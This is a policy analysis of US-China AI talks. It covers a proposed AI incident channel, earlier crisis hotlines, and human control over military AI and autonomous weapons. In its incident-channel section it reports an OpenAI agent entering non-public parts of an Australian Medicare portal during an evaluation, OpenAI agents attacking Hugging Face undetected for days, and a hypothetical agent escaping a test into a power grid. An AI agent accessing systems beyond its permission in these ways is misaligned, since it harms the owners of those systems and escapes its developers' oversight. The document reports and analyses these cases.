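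The special envoy title looks like the weakest predictor. Its absence in May 2019 coincided with a failed visit, but reporters already knew by then that the talks were in trouble, so the missing title added little information. Neither Bessent nor He Lifeng is known to hold such a title for AI, and on this record that is no reason to expect less from them.

These cases cannot show how much access matters, because every envoy had it. That would require comparing them with similar talks led by officials without access. Geneva is the obvious candidate, but neither government had wanted a formal result there. The cases are also skewed toward success, because Meng, Liu, Kerry and Xie are well known partly for producing agreements, and trusted envoys who came home with nothing tend to be forgotten.

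The timing makes it even harder to credit the envoys with the agreements. When Xi sent Meng, he already had strong reasons to avoid sanctions before a state visit, and Kerry and Xie finished their last statement when their presidents needed one. Leaders who have decided to settle often send someone they trust, so a trusted envoy can be a fair sign that an agreement is coming without causing it.

Compliance seems to have depended more on what each government wanted anyway. Xi was already bringing military hackers under control, and China was already building wind and solar power rapidly. The purchase targets were far above what China had been buying, and China missed them. This explanation fits all three cases, but so would several others. A shortfall is also easiest to see in trade because Phase One was the only agreement with a numerical target for its main promise.

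The most useful precedent for the AI talks may be the 2015 agreement's cyber hotline, which had little to do with Meng. The hotline needed a minister in charge on each side, agreed procedures and a plan for testing, and took eleven months to open. At the same pace, the AI incident channel promised in September 2026 would open in late August 2027.

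## The channel for reporting AI incidents

The September 2026 summit texts promise a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents but give no further details. They don't define an incident, set a threshold for sending an alert, or specify who would staff each end of the channel and whether that person would have to answer.

American officials have given different descriptions of what would trigger an alert. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent's original proposal covered incidents serious enough to qualify as national security events. The summit texts omitted that condition. In November Bessent described a direct way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

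If only the country that made the model gives the warning, a government that finds an unknown agent in its power grid has no agreed way to ask whose it is. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, raised other unclear cases in comments published in The Straits Times, including a stolen model and a market crash. A government that suspected the other side of stealing a model would be unlikely to report it through this channel, but a government might want to know if criminals had stolen one.

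People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that the channel was not yet operational and that the two sides had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, VOA (2026) reported on 16 November.

By early December, neither government had announced that the channel was open. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was still arguing for "crisis hotlines and incident reporting" with China (Pearl, 2026, *U.K. Spy Chief Calls For AI ‘Crisis Hotlines’ With China*). She was speaking for Britain and may not know what Washington and Beijing have tested in private. But Washington and Beijing have both publicised smaller steps, so they would probably have announced a working channel.

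The channel would have no means of enforcement or verification. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) therefore treats it as a confidence-building measure, meaning a voluntary arrangement that lowers the risk of accidental escalation by making rivals easier to understand. Such an arrangement is unlikely to include a legal duty to answer, but the two sides could still promise to confirm within, say, an hour that they have read a message.

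### What the company has to find first

If an AI agent built by an American company escaped from a test and got into the control systems of a Chinese electricity supplier, the US government could not warn China until the company noticed the intrusion and reported it.

A case in Australia shows how long that can take. On 18 June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI has reported no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The company learned of the entry in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

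OpenAI discovered the entry in August, 44 to 74 days after it happened, depending on the exact day, and took another 10 to 40 days to report it. More than half the delay came before the company knew about the entry. A faster line between governments would not have shortened either part.

Australia is an American ally and the portal held statistics, so the delay caused embarrassment rather than a crisis. If the agent had entered a Chinese government system, Chinese security staff might have found it in July, when no American official could have explained what it was doing there.

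OpenAI also missed its own agents' July attack on Hugging Face. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports that the attack went on for days without anyone knowing until Hugging Face raised the alarm. If victims often find out first, the channel needs to carry questions as well as warnings. To answer a question, Washington would have to reach someone at each large AI company at any hour, and the companies would need records they could search by target.

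Incidents involving open models are even harder to report, because developers cannot see what other people do with downloaded copies. A Chinese developer might never learn that its model had caused an incident abroad. If Beijing then truthfully denied knowing about the incident, Washington might not believe it.

Even a company that knows about an incident may have no duty to tell the federal government quickly. Al-Sayed (2026) writes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that federal regulation is light and that some recent hacking incidents became known only because companies reported themselves. Companies in California have fifteen days to report an AI catastrophe, but The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) complains that no government body has the power to act on the reports. Fifteen days is a long time if the agent is still inside a power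 grid, and a break-in that exposed no patient records is unlikely to count as a catastrophe.

Chinese rules are stricter on paper. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within hours. But the rules mainly cover incidents on an operator's own network, not what its AI agents do on other people's networks.

The American companies have promised to improve detection. On 3 December firms that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are also to announce controls that keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". The incident in Australia fits that description. The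 milestones CNA lists do not include a deadline for telling the government when those controls fail.

### From one government to the other

No public document specifies who in Washington decides whether a known incident is serious enough to report to Beijing. Bessent, the Commerce Department's model testers and the intelligence agencies could each reasonably ask for another day to investigate.

The governments could base the threshold for an alert on access rather than damage, because nobody knows the extent of the damage in the first hours and waiting to find out would delay the alert. A government would send an alert whenever an agent outside its company's control was on the other country's government, financial or energy networks. The Medicare entry would have qualified as soon as OpenAI found it, before anyone had checked the patient records. The drawback is that many alerts would turn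 out to be trivial.

Contact between senior officials is a poor way to send urgent news. When it is 3 p.m. in Washington in winter, it is 4 a.m. in Beijing. He Lifeng would need an interpreter, and probably an engineer to explain what the agent was doing in the electricity supplier's software. He might also hesitate to take the call, because anything he said would count as China's position. A duty officer can confirm receipt of a message without conceding anything.

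A warning can also reach the right government without reaching the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They thought the rocket might be an American missile, and officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. A warning about an AI agent would likewise have to get from a ministry in Beijing to the engineers who ran the affected network.

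The engineers could check some of the warning by comparing its times and internet addresses with their own records, but not the claim that the break-in was an accident. In June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to explain that American aircraft were flying out only to investigate an Israeli attack on an American ship, the USS Liberty. Soviet ships were following the American fleet and could see what the planes did. Chinese officials have no comparable way to see what instructions an American company gave its agent.

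A warning is more believable if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because it reveals access that a spy would want to keep. An explanation that comes after the victim has found the intruder proves little, since the access has already been exposed. If a company takes six weeks or more to notice an intrusion by its own agent, the victim may find it first, leaving the company's government able only to explain it afterward.

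The governments also need to know what to do after an alert, but they have published nothing about it. Presumably the company should stop the agent while the receiving side disconnects the affected systems and holds off on any retaliation. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November that the two countries lack shared criteria for sending a notice and a common understanding of how to respond. According to EconoTimes's summary of his argument, one side could therefore mistake a technical event for an attack.

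In the worst case, which experts describe in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, the two governments may have only minutes to correct the mistake. Most incidents would leave hours or days, but a system that depends on two ministers reaching each other could waste that time too.

### The record of earlier hotlines

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and used it dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks. Caspar Weinberger, President Ronald Reagan's defense secretary, called it "invaluable in major crises".

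In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to add a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. Staff at the centres work around the clock, sending routine messages, such as notices of missile launches, in fixed formats. Al-Sayed points out that such formats would be useful for AI because agreeing on them forces governments to settle technical and organisational questions in advance. In 2013 the two governments agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents as well, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used this link to warn Russia about interference in the American election.

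Routine messages can also survive a breakdown in relations. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep sending notices of missile launches under an older agreement. This supports a low threshold for AI alerts, since staff who exchange routine messages every week know that the line works and who is on the other end.

The nuclear centres have one large advantage over an AI channel, because governments own their missiles and know when they launch one. Al-Sayed is right that an AI channel can be no better than the companies' reporting. But she seems to go too far in concluding that copying the centres would be pointless unless governments also regulated AI companies and held them accountable. OpenAI did eventually tell Australia, as far as is known without any law compelling it, and even a late warning can help a victim find out what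 an intruder left behind.

The United States and China announced a secure telephone link between their presidents in April 1998. In 2008 they added the Defense Telephone Link between the two defence ministries. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* lists four crises in which these lines did not help.

| Crisis | What happened on the line |
|---|---|
| American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | American calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered |
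| Collision of American and Chinese military aircraft near Hainan island, 2001 | American calls on the hotline went unanswered |
| Visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, 2022 | China left the defence link dormant |
| Chinese balloon over the United States, 2023 | China left the defence link dormant |

The defence link is also slow by design. A call requires 48 hours' notice, according to Logogram, so the link is poorly suited to emergencies.

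Military leaders have reached each other at other times. In October 2020, after American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an attack, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart to tell him that none was coming. Milley was probably easier to believe because the two men had known each other for about five years. Crisis Group says the hotlines and defence dialogues have together contributed to stability, but calls them "imperfectly implemented".

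Beijing's silence appears deliberate. A commentary in China-US Focus criticises Washington for emphasising how to manage a crisis after it has begun, whereas China wants the United States not to provoke one. On this view, if Chinese officers always answered the phone, American ships and aircraft could approach China more safely.

The objection is weaker for AI accidents. Neither government would have ordered a runaway agent into the other's networks, so there would be no provocation to punish by refusing to talk. China also has its own AI developers and may one day need to send a warning. However, an AI incident could happen during a dispute over Taiwan, and Beijing might then ignore calls about AI along with all the others.

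### Proposals for the new line

The idea of an AI hotline is older than the 2026 talks. In June 2024, a month after the Geneva round, Lawfare published a proposal that presented crisis communication as a second layer of defence in case efforts to prevent an incident fail.

One dispute is whether AI needs its own communication line. Logogram argues that it does, because the people on existing lines lack the expertise to judge what an AI incident means, and those lines are slow and have become politicized. Crisis Group, writing about military crises in general, suggests that better use of existing mechanisms may sometimes be the most promising option.

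Both arguments have merit. New equipment would not help if China chose not to answer, and the old lines would connect people who could not explain the problem to each other. Putting AI specialists on an existing secure line might be enough. The American end of the nuclear link is already staffed around the clock, but it belongs to the State Department, which has no known role in the 2026 dialogue.

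LaRoche calls a hotline "a step in the right direction" and points to Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example. He also complains that criteria are missing, and the two governments could begin there. Their officials could compare which of a dozen past cases, including the Medicare one, they would have reported. They would quickly learn whether they meant the same thing by "serious", and neither government would have to reveal much.

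The permanent body that Godek and Elmgren recommend would let the two sides develop ways to communicate before a crisis. Regular meetings between engineers would also help each side judge how far to trust the other's warnings.

### Why a government might not want to warn

A useful alert has to tell the other side something about how the agent got in. That may reveal what the sender's best models can do, and perhaps a flaw in software that the sender also uses. The reply can also reveal information, because if Chinese officials confirm a break-in, they show that the system was vulnerable and how quickly they detect break-ins.

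Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, EconoTimes reported, but he warned that distrust could hinder even this. Under this approach, an alert could name the affected systems and the internet addresses to block without revealing how the model discovered the flaw. The receiver would take longer to find the flaw on its own, but would know where to look.

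The harder problem is that a government could order a break-in and, if caught, use the channel to falsely blame a runaway AI agent. The channel adds little to this danger, because the government could make the same claim at a press conference. It might even reduce the danger, because the other side would have a record of earlier excuses and would notice if the supposed accidents kept happening in military networks.

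The channel itself would create a risk of false warnings. One side could report an imaginary agent to see which systems the other checked first, or to make it switch off something important. The receiver's best protection is to look for the agent in its own records before shutting anything down, which again requires people on duty who know how to do this.

Al-Sayed worries instead that a channel between governments would draw attention away from the companies whose failures caused the incident. Officials who have just settled a matter quietly with Beijing may not want to reopen it by investigating OpenAI. The governments could reduce this risk by publishing how many alerts they sent and which developers were involved, though the companies would surely object.

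### Who answers the phone

Each government announced the channel in one sentence, which took little effort and is therefore weak evidence that it plans to use the channel. Staffing the channel would be stronger evidence, because a government that does not plan to send or answer messages has little use for duty officers.

Staffing one seat around the clock takes about five full-time employees, because a week has 168 hours and people take holidays and fall ill. Having both a Chinese-speaking duty officer and an AI engineer on every shift would take about ten people on the American side. Either government could easily pay for that, but finding the engineers would be harder.

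The duty officer would also need authority to call an AI company at night and demand an answer, and to send a first message without waiting for several departments to agree. A president or vice premier would probably have to impose this arrangement on other officials, who would lose some control over what their government tells its main rival.

If assistants to Bessent and He Lifeng staff the channel, it will probably serve to stop an incident from upsetting the trade talks. Staffing it instead with model testers from the Commerce Department and officials from China's Cyberspace Administration would suggest that both governments expect technical emergencies.

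The lack of any named staff by early December proves little. The 2015 cyber hotline took eleven months to open, and the AI channel was less than three months old. Some of the work may also be secret. Once the line is connected, each government can judge the other's progress more easily than outsiders can, by sending a routine message in the middle of the other side's night and timing the reply.

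## Military AI and human control

The incident channel would carry warnings about AI systems that act in ways nobody intended. Military use raises a different problem, because a commander may deliberately hand a decision to a machine. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that statement. In Shenzhen two years later, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed on a much wider rule for military decisions. Neither government has published a text of that rule.

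### The sentence from Lima

The American and Chinese readouts share one key phrase, "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the American text the presidents "affirmed" that such control was needed, while China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) that they "stressed" it.

The American readout adds that the two leaders wanted to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese readout leaves this out, though apparently not as a refusal. About three and a half hours later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes it in nearly the same words. China had already called for a "prudent and responsible" attitude to military AI in an October 2023 governance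 proposal, so the phrase may have come from the Chinese side.

The nuclear sentence does not mention AI, but both governments placed it among their remarks on AI. In *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported it for Reuters as an agreement that people, not AI, should make these decisions. That is the natural reading, though it is a little stronger than the text.

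The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called the sentence the one notable development in an American readout that otherwise largely repeated the one from Woodside. In The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan said he did not think anyone was about to give an AI system control of nuclear weapons. He worried that in the long term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything in those spaces". He called the sentence a basic principle to build on, but said he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would do so.

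When a reporter reminded Sullivan that China had refused to sign a text on AI and nuclear weapons at a summit in Seoul two months earlier, he would not explain what had changed. China may have accepted the Lima sentence because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Seoul text called for human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" that decision, which would extend to the computer systems used to warn a president of incoming missiles.

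In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger. If an AI system gave a president a similar alarm today, he might have ten minutes to respond. He would still control the decision in the sense of the Lima statement, even if all his information came from the AI system and no person had checked it.

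Outsiders have no good way to check whether either country keeps to the statement on human control. Satellite images can show missile silos, but not whether the software in a command bunker requires a person's approval before a launch. The same computer could recommend a launch or order one, depending on a few lines of code that an engineer could change the day after an inspection. Neither government would allow such an inspection, because an enemy could use what it learned to disable the command system. Intelligence agencies may learn something from military exercises and from how each side trains its launch officers, but they would still be guessing about what the software does.

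Neither leader probably gave up anything he wanted. The United States had been committed since 2022 to keeping a person "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, and Xi, who has spent years tightening his control over the armed forces, seems unlikely to give a computer the power to start a nuclear war. Any temptation to do so is more likely to come from shorter warning times. According to the Pentagon's annual reports on China, Chinese forces are learning to launch on warning of an attack, as American forces can already do. Launching on warning leaves leaders only minutes to judge whether the warning is real.

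### What Bessent said, and what Beijing said

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in two ways in one CNBC interview reported by Reuters. The table shows his words alongside what Trump and Xi said.

| Speaker | Wording | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent | Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI must not be autonomous for "major military actions" | All military decisions, with a stricter rule for major ones |
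| Bessent, later in the interview | "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Only the start of major operations |
| Trump, at the White House | "Joint guardrails" | Unclear |
| Xi, in the Chinese account | AI should remain "under human control" | All AI, with no rule for armed forces |

Bessent's second version, which requires only that a person launch the operation, is much weaker than his first, which applies to every decision along the way. A general could approve an air campaign and let an AI system choose a thousand targets over the following week. The campaign would meet the second version but might not meet the first.

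He may have been speaking loosely on television, but VOA found no written statement of the understanding, so his remarks are the only detailed record of it. Headlines also differ on what he meant. Report's *Trump and Xi agree to restrict AI use in military operations* (2026) overstates the understanding, because under either version armed forces could use as much AI as they liked as long as a person took part.

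The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. It does quote Trump as saying that the United States does not support independence for Taiwan, according to HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*. Beijing was evidently willing to publicise an American statement it liked, which makes the omission more significant. Either Chinese officials did not think the military understanding was worth publicising, or they did not regard it as an agreement.

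In Washington in September, Xi had already called for human control of AI, so Bessent may have taken a familiar Chinese phrase that Trump agreed to in conversation and given it a military meaning. Or he may have heard Xi say something more specific. Chinese officials have not contradicted him, though they would have had reason to if the claim embarrassed them.

Bessent said the leaders also discussed preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but he does not mention Lima in any report of the interview. A nuclear launch would be a major military action by any definition, so the understanding would cover it. The understanding is the closest the Trump administration has come to adopting the Lima sentence. Trump also met Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin together in Shenzhen, but Bessent attributed the understanding only to Trump and Xi.

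### "Involved" and "major"

Many warships carry an automatic gun for shooting down missiles. A missile flying just above the waves at 900 metres a second might come over the horizon 27 kilometres away and hit the ship 30 seconds later. The gun's range is only about two kilometres, which the missile crosses in a little over two seconds. No officer can approve each burst of fire in that time, so crews can switch the gun to a mode in which it finds, tracks and shoots at missiles by itself.

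Bessent's word "involved" could mean at least three things here:

- An officer approves each shot.
- A sailor watches the gun and can switch it off.
- The captain turned on the automatic mode earlier, when he expected an attack.

If human control means that a person must approve each shot, both navies would have to give up automatic ship defences that have existed for decades, and neither will. If it means only that a person launched the weapon, the rule allows almost anything. Someone could send out a drone to hunt for tanks over a large area for several hours, lose radio contact, and still claim that a person was involved. Requiring that a person be able to stop the weapon is more useful, but the rule must also specify how long that person has to act and what they can see.

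Even a person who gives the order to fire may have little control. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had identified the jet as an enemy missile, and the soldiers, who had little time to check, accepted the identification. Their involvement did not help because they had no better information than the computer.

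Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, it could become common for commanders under wartime pressure to rely on AI recommendations. He added that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, widen or prolong a war, and said this work should be done before such an error causes terrible harm.

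The word "major" is just as open to interpretation, and neither government has published a definition of it. Size is a poor measure in the cases that worry people most, because an action as small as shooting down one Chinese aircraft with a pilot in it could start a war. Damage is a poor measure too, because a commander does not know it until afterwards.

A list of targets would work better. The two governments could agree that only a person may order an attack on crewed ships and aircraft, early-warning satellites, command centres or anything connected with nuclear weapons. Officers could apply the list in advance, and engineers could build it into a weapon. It would still allow automatic guns that shoot at missiles.

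Cyberattacks would need separate treatment. An AI agent that breaks into a power grid on military orders kills nobody at first and may take thousands of small steps without human approval. Bessent did not say whether such an attack counts as military action.

### The defence ministries

Published reports of Bessent's interview do not name a defence official from either country as a participant in the Shenzhen talks. One may still have taken part, since Rediff published a photograph of the two leaders meeting with their delegations and no list of the delegates is public. But the Treasury secretary made the announcement, the White House did not respond to The Epoch Times' request for comment, and nobody has described an order to either country's forces.

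Civilians also dominated in Lima. The Chinese readout names two officials who attended with Xi, neither of whom commands troops: Cai Qi, who runs the Party leader's office, and Wang Yi. Sullivan presented the result for the American side. The leaders can make such a promise because each commands his country's armed forces, but they need soldiers to turn it into procedures. Sullivan at least had a staff whose job included working with the Pentagon.

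The two militaries have their own channels. The American readout from Lima lists four that had resumed over the previous year: high-level contacts, annual policy talks between the defence ministries, meetings on safety at sea, and calls between regional commanders. It covers AI in a separate paragraph. The public summaries of the defence talks are mostly about Taiwan, the South China Sea, and encounters between ships and aircraft, and AI is not a regular topic. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, in Kuala Lumpur in autumn 2025, he announced channels to keep incidents from escalating, without mentioning AI.

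There is no published indication that the planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries will cover AI. It would still be a natural place for rules on uncrewed weapons, because the officers who must follow it will presumably help write it. They could start with a practical question, such as how an American destroyer should signal to a Chinese drone boat that has nobody on board to answer the radio.

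Military contacts are an unreliable route because they have been suspended before. But the alternative is for Bessent and He Lifeng to negotiate about weapons, which neither of their offices knows much about.

### What each country already requires

The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further operator intervention. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before development and again before forces receive them.

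The directive has exceptions. Weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks do not need the special review if an operator supervises them, so the automatic gun is allowed. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons.

A country that follows this directive could say with some justification that a person is always involved. The Pentagon said nearly that early in 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic, which did not want its models used in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused to let a supplier set the limits, but its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement either. The summit result that Bessent announced in November was therefore close to what the Pentagon had claimed as its own policy nine months earlier.

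China has called since 2018 for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, which sounds stricter. Its definition is so narrow that the ban would cover very little. In a paper for UN talks in 2022, it listed five features that a weapon must have before it counts as unacceptable:

1. It is lethal.
2. It works without any human intervention or control during its entire mission.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
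4. It kills without distinguishing between targets.
5. It can learn by itself and develop in ways that people did not expect.

A drone with a working off switch lacks the third of the five features, so it counts as acceptable. A drone that can tell soldiers from civilians also counts as acceptable. Few generals would want a weapon with all five features, because it would be as dangerous to their own side as to the enemy.

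Under these two policies, both armed forces could honour the Shenzhen understanding without changing any of their weapons. That makes it more plausible that Xi agreed to it, though it is less clear what he agreed to change.

### The international declarations

Since 2023, governments have produced several declarations on military AI, none of them legally binding. Three came from summits on responsible AI in the military domain, held in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña, Spain.

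| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US Political Declaration, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Lima sentence, November 2024 | Published | Published |
| Principles, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Announced by Bessent | Not confirmed |

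The Hague text called for little more than responsible use and further discussion, and about 60 countries supported it. Through the Political Declaration, the United States tried to spread rules much like those in Directive 3000.09, including legal reviews, testing, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 countries have endorsed the declaration. The first version, from February 2023, also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage from the final version in November.

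About 60 countries endorsed the Seoul text. At A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of 20 principles, including human responsibility for weapons that use AI. The United States, which had supported both earlier summit texts, did not sign.

Votes at the United Nations show a similar change. The General Assembly has passed yearly resolutions calling for work on autonomous weapons. The United States voted for the 2024 resolution and against the 2025 one, while China abstained both times.

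China has avoided detailed texts drafted by the United States or its allies, and the Trump administration has avoided nearly all multilateral texts. A single sentence agreed between the two presidents is the only kind of commitment both governments have recently been willing to make. This suits Trump, who objects to global rules but likes personal agreements, and Xi doesn't have to sign a list of commitments written by Western governments. The drawback is that other countries with advanced weapons, most importantly Russia, have promised nothing.

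### A command for autonomous weapons

Five days after the White House announced the results of the September summit, Hegseth told troops at Quantico, Virginia, that the Pentagon would create Autonomous Warfare Command. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that a four-star officer will lead the command, which will have powers like those of a military service so it can spread autonomous and robotic systems faster than normal purchasing allows. The United States last created a new command in 2019, for space, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026).

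The command does not exist yet. It was about a year away when Hegseth spoke, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Until then, a preparatory effort called Project Agincourt will bring soldiers, engineers and companies together to test weapons in exercises and, where possible, in combat. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported in October that each service will also set up its own part of the command.

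These plans don't break the Shenzhen understanding. An autonomous drone can still have an operator, and neither Military Times nor MeriTalk reports any change to Directive 3000.09. But the office that now oversees uncrewed systems reports directly to the deputy defense secretary, Steven Feinberg. He is responsible for getting these weapons to the troops quickly, and his post also allows him to waive the directive's review, which is the slowest step.

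Human control is also harder to maintain when one person supervises many drones. Hegseth compared massed drones to the wind and rain of a thunderstorm. Suppose one operator supervises 100 drones and each finds a possible target once every ten minutes. The operator would have six seconds for each decision, without a break, and could approve every target while still formally being "involved". Allowing a full minute for each decision would take ten operators, which is affordable, but someone would have to approve the funding.

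Jamming makes human control even harder. Drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Korea Times, and both armies try to jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. An obvious response is to let the drone finish the attack on its own. Chinese forces would face the same choice in a war over Taiwan. Liao told VOA that the PLA wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its enemies.

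### Does an unwritten principle matter?

Bessent argued that the AI race would not affect the understanding because it has "nothing to do with competition". That is true in peacetime, when neither side gains much from letting a machine fire first, but in a war, a side that waits for human approval may lose ships to one that does not. According to Frudd, when Trump announced guardrails at a press conference, he also said that "whoever wins SI wins", which an officer could reasonably take as an instruction to hurry.

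The better argument for the understanding is that neither leader wants to lose control of his own forces, and leaders can keep a promise that serves their own interests without inspectors. The understanding may also help people inside each government who already want restraint. A Pentagon lawyer who objects to a new weapon can now quote the Treasury secretary on what the president agreed, and a Chinese officer can quote Xi. This is a small advantage, but it can sometimes decide arguments inside ministries.

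Unwritten or one-sided promises have worked before. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service, and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. They signed no treaty, but each listed what he would remove, and each government could see at least some of the weapons being withdrawn. By contrast, neither country is known to have removed, stopped or changed anything because of Shenzhen.

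At present, the stronger case is that the agreement changes nothing. Both countries' policies already allow everything they are known to be building, the agreement's two key words are undefined, and only one side has described it. The Lima sentence is narrower but harder to abandon. Both governments published it, so a leader who dropped it would have to contradict his own foreign ministry or his predecessor.

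Public steps by the two governments could change this assessment. They could release matching definitions, or put AI on the agenda of the defence ministries' annual talks and name the officers responsible. New national rules would be stronger evidence, because they bind people who were not at the summit. In June Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced two bills to protect human judgment and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI, but neither has passed. If the administration supported one of them, it would accept a limit that is hard to drop quietly. A Chinese regulation requiring human approval for particular kinds of attack would be just as informative, though the PLA might keep it secret.

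A revision of Directive 3000.09 that removed the senior reviews would point the other way. So would a weapon on either side that hunts for people and that no operator can recall. An early hint may come on 28 January 2027, when a Pentagon study of future warfare is due. Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey (founder of the weapons company Anduril) and former House Speaker Newt Gingrich are leading it.

The simplest test could come sooner, if Trump and Xi meet in Miami in mid-December. Their staffs could include Bessent's sentence in both governments' summaries of the meeting. That would settle whether Xi agreed to it, though its terms would still be undefined.

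## How trade and security disputes affect the talks

Most disputes between Washington and Beijing have little to do with AI safety, but they can still stop the AI talks or change what officials discuss. This can happen in four ways.

- One government suspends talks to punish the other, often over a different subject.
- One government asks for a concession elsewhere, such as looser chip rules, in return for its cooperation.
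- Trade meetings and deadlines determine when officials discuss AI.
- The same officials handle both subjects, so a quarrel over tariffs or chips uses up their time and goodwill.

There is no public sign that either government has suspended the 2026 dialogue. Both have suspended other talks in recent years, and Beijing in particular has been selective about which ones.

### Suspending talks as punishment

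Three days after Nancy Pelosi landed in Taiwan in August 2022, China announced eight countermeasures. It cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, transnational crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal immigrants (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2022). China Daily reported that a defence ministry spokesman called the measures a "necessary warning".

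The table shows how long five of these channels stayed closed.

| Channel that China closed in August 2022 | Reopened | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | November 2022 | 3 months |
| Defence policy talks | January 2024 | 17 months |
| Cooperation on drugs | January 2024 | Almost 18 months |
| Meetings on safety at sea | April 2024 | 20 months |
| Talks between regional commanders | September 2024 | 25 months |

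All five reopened only after Biden and Xi had met, in Bali for climate and at Woodside a year later for the others.

None of the eight measures covered trade or finance. Economic officials kept talking, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen met Liu He in Zurich in January 2023. Beijing probably spared those talks because it needed them. It had less to lose by giving up the military talks, since the Pentagon seems to have wanted them more than Beijing did.

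Washington has also put off talks. In February 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing hours before he was due to leave, because a Chinese surveillance balloon was drifting over the United States. After an American fighter jet shot the balloon down, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The Chinese ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere. Blinken made the trip that June.

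Beijing gave a similar reason when it put arms control talks on hold in July 2024. Foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). He said the United States had to respect China's core interests before the talks could continue.

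China may have used the arms sales partly as an excuse to refuse more nuclear talks. The two governments had held only one round of those talks, in November 2023, and American officials had already complained that China was not responding to their proposals. Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, treats Lin's statement as confirmation that China had rejected the offer of more talks. Six weeks after the statement, Beijing still agreed to a second round of talks on AI.

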